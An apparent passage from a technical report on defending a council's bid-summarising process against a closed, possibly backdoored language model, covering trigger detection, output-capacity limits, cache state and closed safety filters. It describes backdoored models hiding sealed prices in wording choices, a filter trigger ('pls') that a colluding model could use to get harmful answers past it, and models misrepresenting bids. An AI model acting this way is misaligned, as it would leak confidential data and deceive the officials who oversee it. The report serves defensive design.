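A supplier might not use the most sophisticated method, so searching for backdoors is still worthwhile. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses three common features of backdoored models. They tend to repeat fragments of the data used to plant the backdoor, their attention concentrates on the trigger, and an incomplete trigger often still activates the backdoor. The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them as possible triggers. It needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only through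 an online interface, and it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

Vaguer triggers are harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

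*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of searching for backdoor triggers on about 800 models built with backdoors, and no method reliably found every backdoor. The simplest method tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often they provoked the bad behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. An inspector without that help would have to try the whole vocabulary, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion two-token phrases.

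In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) searched the weights without running the model and recovered a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Attackers who trained against the method could defeat its ranking, although traces of the trigger remained in the weights.

The council has no weights to scan, so it could test the model only by prompting it and reading its answers. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, fed each answer back to the model as its next prompt, so that the text drifted towards the data used to fine-tune it. This exposed backdoors in five of six models, but only 19.2% of the starting prompts led to one. If prompts succeeded independently at that rate, ten would find a backdoor about 88% of the time (1 − 0.808¹⁰). That assumption fails, because the sixth model revealed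 nothing in 20 attempts, so a clean result would lower the council's suspicion without removing it. Imamura's design might do better, since it could run a weight scanner inside the TEE and sign the result without disclosing the weights.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate this with a program *P* that adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n* and is wrong on 15% of inputs. Instead of asking it for *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and computes

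*P*( *P*(*x* + *u*) + *P*(*y* − *u*) ).

To add 7 + 5 modulo 100 with the random number *u* = 38, the program calculates 7 + 38 = 45 and 5 − 38 = 67, then 45 + 67 = 12. It never receives the question 7 + 5, so an error planted for that input has no effect. If each calculation is right 85% of the time and errors are independent, all three are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

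The technique requires the right answers to follow a mathematical pattern, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Bid summaries follow no such pattern, so there is no rule for splitting a bid into random pieces and reassembling a summary from them. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed another defence, which adds noise to each input and averages the answers. That works if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, but a trainer who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger.

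The council can similarly round prices to the nearest thousand pounds before the model reads them. This would destroy a trigger in the last digits, like the one in the loan example, but not a trigger phrase in the bidder's description of the work.

### How much a permitted answer can carry

If the council can't tell by inspection whether the model is honest, it can still calculate how much the model could reveal. As with the signals from a Ryoan module, one of *L* possible answers carries at most log₂ *L* bits, whatever the weights contain.

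| What the gateway accepts | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of 8 labels | 8 | 3 bits |
| A score from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| A ranking of 10 bids | 3,628,800 | 21.8 bits |
| 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 15,600 bits, or 2 kilobytes |

These figures are upper limits. To reach the last one, the model would have to use every sequence of 1,000 tokens equally often, and nearly all of them are gibberish. The limit also includes the honest content of the answer. A readable summary leaves less room for hidden data, but a model can still use a code to choose between equally good wordings. With one free choice between two wordings every 20 tokens, a 1,000-token summary could hide 50 bits. A price in whole pounds below ten million takes 24 bits, so the summary could hide two sealed prices.

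Nobody can measure how many such choices a closed model has, so the council can be sure only of the ceiling, and only if it counts every signal. If the model may refuse to answer, eight labels become nine outcomes, or 3.2 bits. If the model always answers but an observer can distinguish eight response times, eight labels become 64 outcomes, or 6 bits. Ryoan's fixed output size removes only one such signal, the answer's length.

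If each answer is one of *L* labels, *k* answers carry at most *k* log₂ *L* bits. At three bits per label, a sealed price could leak in eight answers and a 128-bit encryption key in 43. A gateway that allowed 100 labels a day would let out at most 300 bits a day. At that rate, leaking as much as one 1,000-token answer can carry would take 52 days, but the key could leak in less than half a day. A rate limit therefore protects large secrets, such as a set of documents, much better than small ones.

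Both kinds of limit make the model less useful. A label can't explain why a bid failed, and a bidder who corrects a mistake may have to wait for another answer. The council could write eight letters in advance and let the model choose which one to send. Bidders would get readable text, and each choice would reveal at most three bits. The official could still get a free-text summary, but publishing it would release any data hidden in it, as with the moderated video.

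The ceiling also restricts inspectors. Hasan and Hossain's method needs free text, so the council would have to test the model before limiting its output to labels. Kaneko likewise notes that a defender can learn only a limited amount from each query.

Another approach is to check that the answers came from the declared model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes having a separate trusted server verify a sample of outputs. That server can be slow, so its code can be simple enough for people to check. The check guards against a compromised server that hides stolen data in its answers. It wouldn't expose a backdoor in the weights, because the trusted server would check the answers against the same backdoored model.

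### What the model still has from earlier requests

Lampson's rules and Ryoan's both forbid a confined program from keeping state between requests. A model that remembered earlier bids could put part of a rival's price into each three-bit label.

Agents keep more of this state than ordinary web services do. Forough and colleagues list conversation histories, searchable stores of past documents, fine-tuned adapters (extra weights that adjust a model), and the key–value cache, which holds intermediate results so the model needn't process the same text again. Deleting a customer's record is fairly simple, but a cache stores the same information as a large array of numbers with no obvious boundary around one customer's data. Forough and colleagues conclude that protected hardware can hide this state from the operator but only partly separates customers who share the hardware. It also doesn't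 stop an operator from restoring an old copy of stored data unless the system has an additional safeguard.

Attesting the weights doesn't show what a model has in memory, because two copies can have the same hash while one has an empty cache and the other has just read nine bids. The council would need to read the loader's code and confirm that it clears the memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that customers be able to check that a service doesn't save, copy or log their data. Under MICA, the council could instead start a new Realm for each bid.

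A full reset can waste work because the model has to process the council's own instructions again each time. A loader could process them before any bid arrives, save the resulting cache and restore it for each bid, much as Ryoan restores a module's memory. Caches that depend on customers' text are riskier because, if several customers share one, a faster reply may reveal that somebody else recently sent the same text.

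Separating the bids prevents the model from comparing them, but an ordinary program can still compare scores or prices. The model would read each bid in a fresh Realm and return a number from 0 to 100, and the council's code would sort the ten numbers. A written comparison of the bidders' plans requires a model that has read all of them, so the council would have to keep that comparison away from the bidders.

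### When the filter is also a closed model

The gateway may use a second model to decide whether an answer is safe to release. Such a filter is usually a classifier, the kind of model that Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem concerns. If the council buys a closed filter, it will have a second component that it can't inspect, located at the only exit.

Hughes and colleagues built filters with this flaw. The filters labelled harmful messages "unsafe", but switched to "safe" if the word "pls" appeared. If one supplier provided both the council's model and its filter, the model could add the trigger to its own answers to get harmful ones past the filter. Buying them from different suppliers makes this harder, though the suppliers could still collude.

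The filter can do much less harm if it can only approve or reject answers. In its own Realm, with no other output, it adds at most one bit per answer to what an observer can learn. If it can also rewrite answers, it could hide data in them, up to the full capacity of the text. The gateway's ordinary code should check the length, format, links and recipient after the filter has decided, so that a compromised filter can't approve a new destination. A label check like the one in FIDES could do part of this work without a model, but it would over-label some data.

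A filter that can only refuse still has some influence. It could block favourable summaries of one firm's bids and let the others through, and the official would see only that some summaries were missing. The gateway should therefore report every refusal and keep the blocked text for the official to read.

A second filter catches more bad answers but also blocks more legitimate ones. If each filter wrongly rejects 5% of legitimate answers and their mistakes are independent, together they reject almost 10% (1 − 0.95²).

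### Bounded harm and unreliable answers

Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume that it may have a backdoor. This is a strong argument for isolation, because finding the backdoor may be mathematically infeasible, while a gateway only has to enforce a list of destinations and formats that people can read. If the firmware and gateway work correctly, a model with a perfectly hidden backdoor is under the same limits as a model without one, though these limits don't cover hardware side channels. Money spent on a small, well-checked gateway probably does more to keep the bids secret than money spent on scanning the weights.

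The argument doesn't cover the quality of the model's answers, which Al Sadi and colleagues assume. Restricting the output format helps little, since one false bit is enough to turn "reject" into "accept". The model influences the council because the official trusts its summary, and no connection rule limits that trust.

The council therefore needs evidence from outside the model. An official could read a random sample of bids in full and compare them with their summaries. If the model misrepresented 5% of the bids and the official checked 20 from a large collection, the chance of catching at least one would be about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A backdoor that affected one bid in 1,000 would go undetected almost every time. Random sampling works worst for rare, targeted behaviour, which is what a supplier would want to hide. Reading every winning bid before signing the contract would use the official's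 time better, because a corrupt bidder gains only by winning. It wouldn't reveal a better bid that the model had unfairly marked down, so the official should also read the closest losers.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on the task. An ordinary program can easily recalculate the total price in a bid, so the council can safely use a closed model to extract the figures if the program also confirms that each one appears in the original document. Judging whether a summary is fair takes nearly as long as reading the bid, so a model saves little work on summaries that someone has to check.
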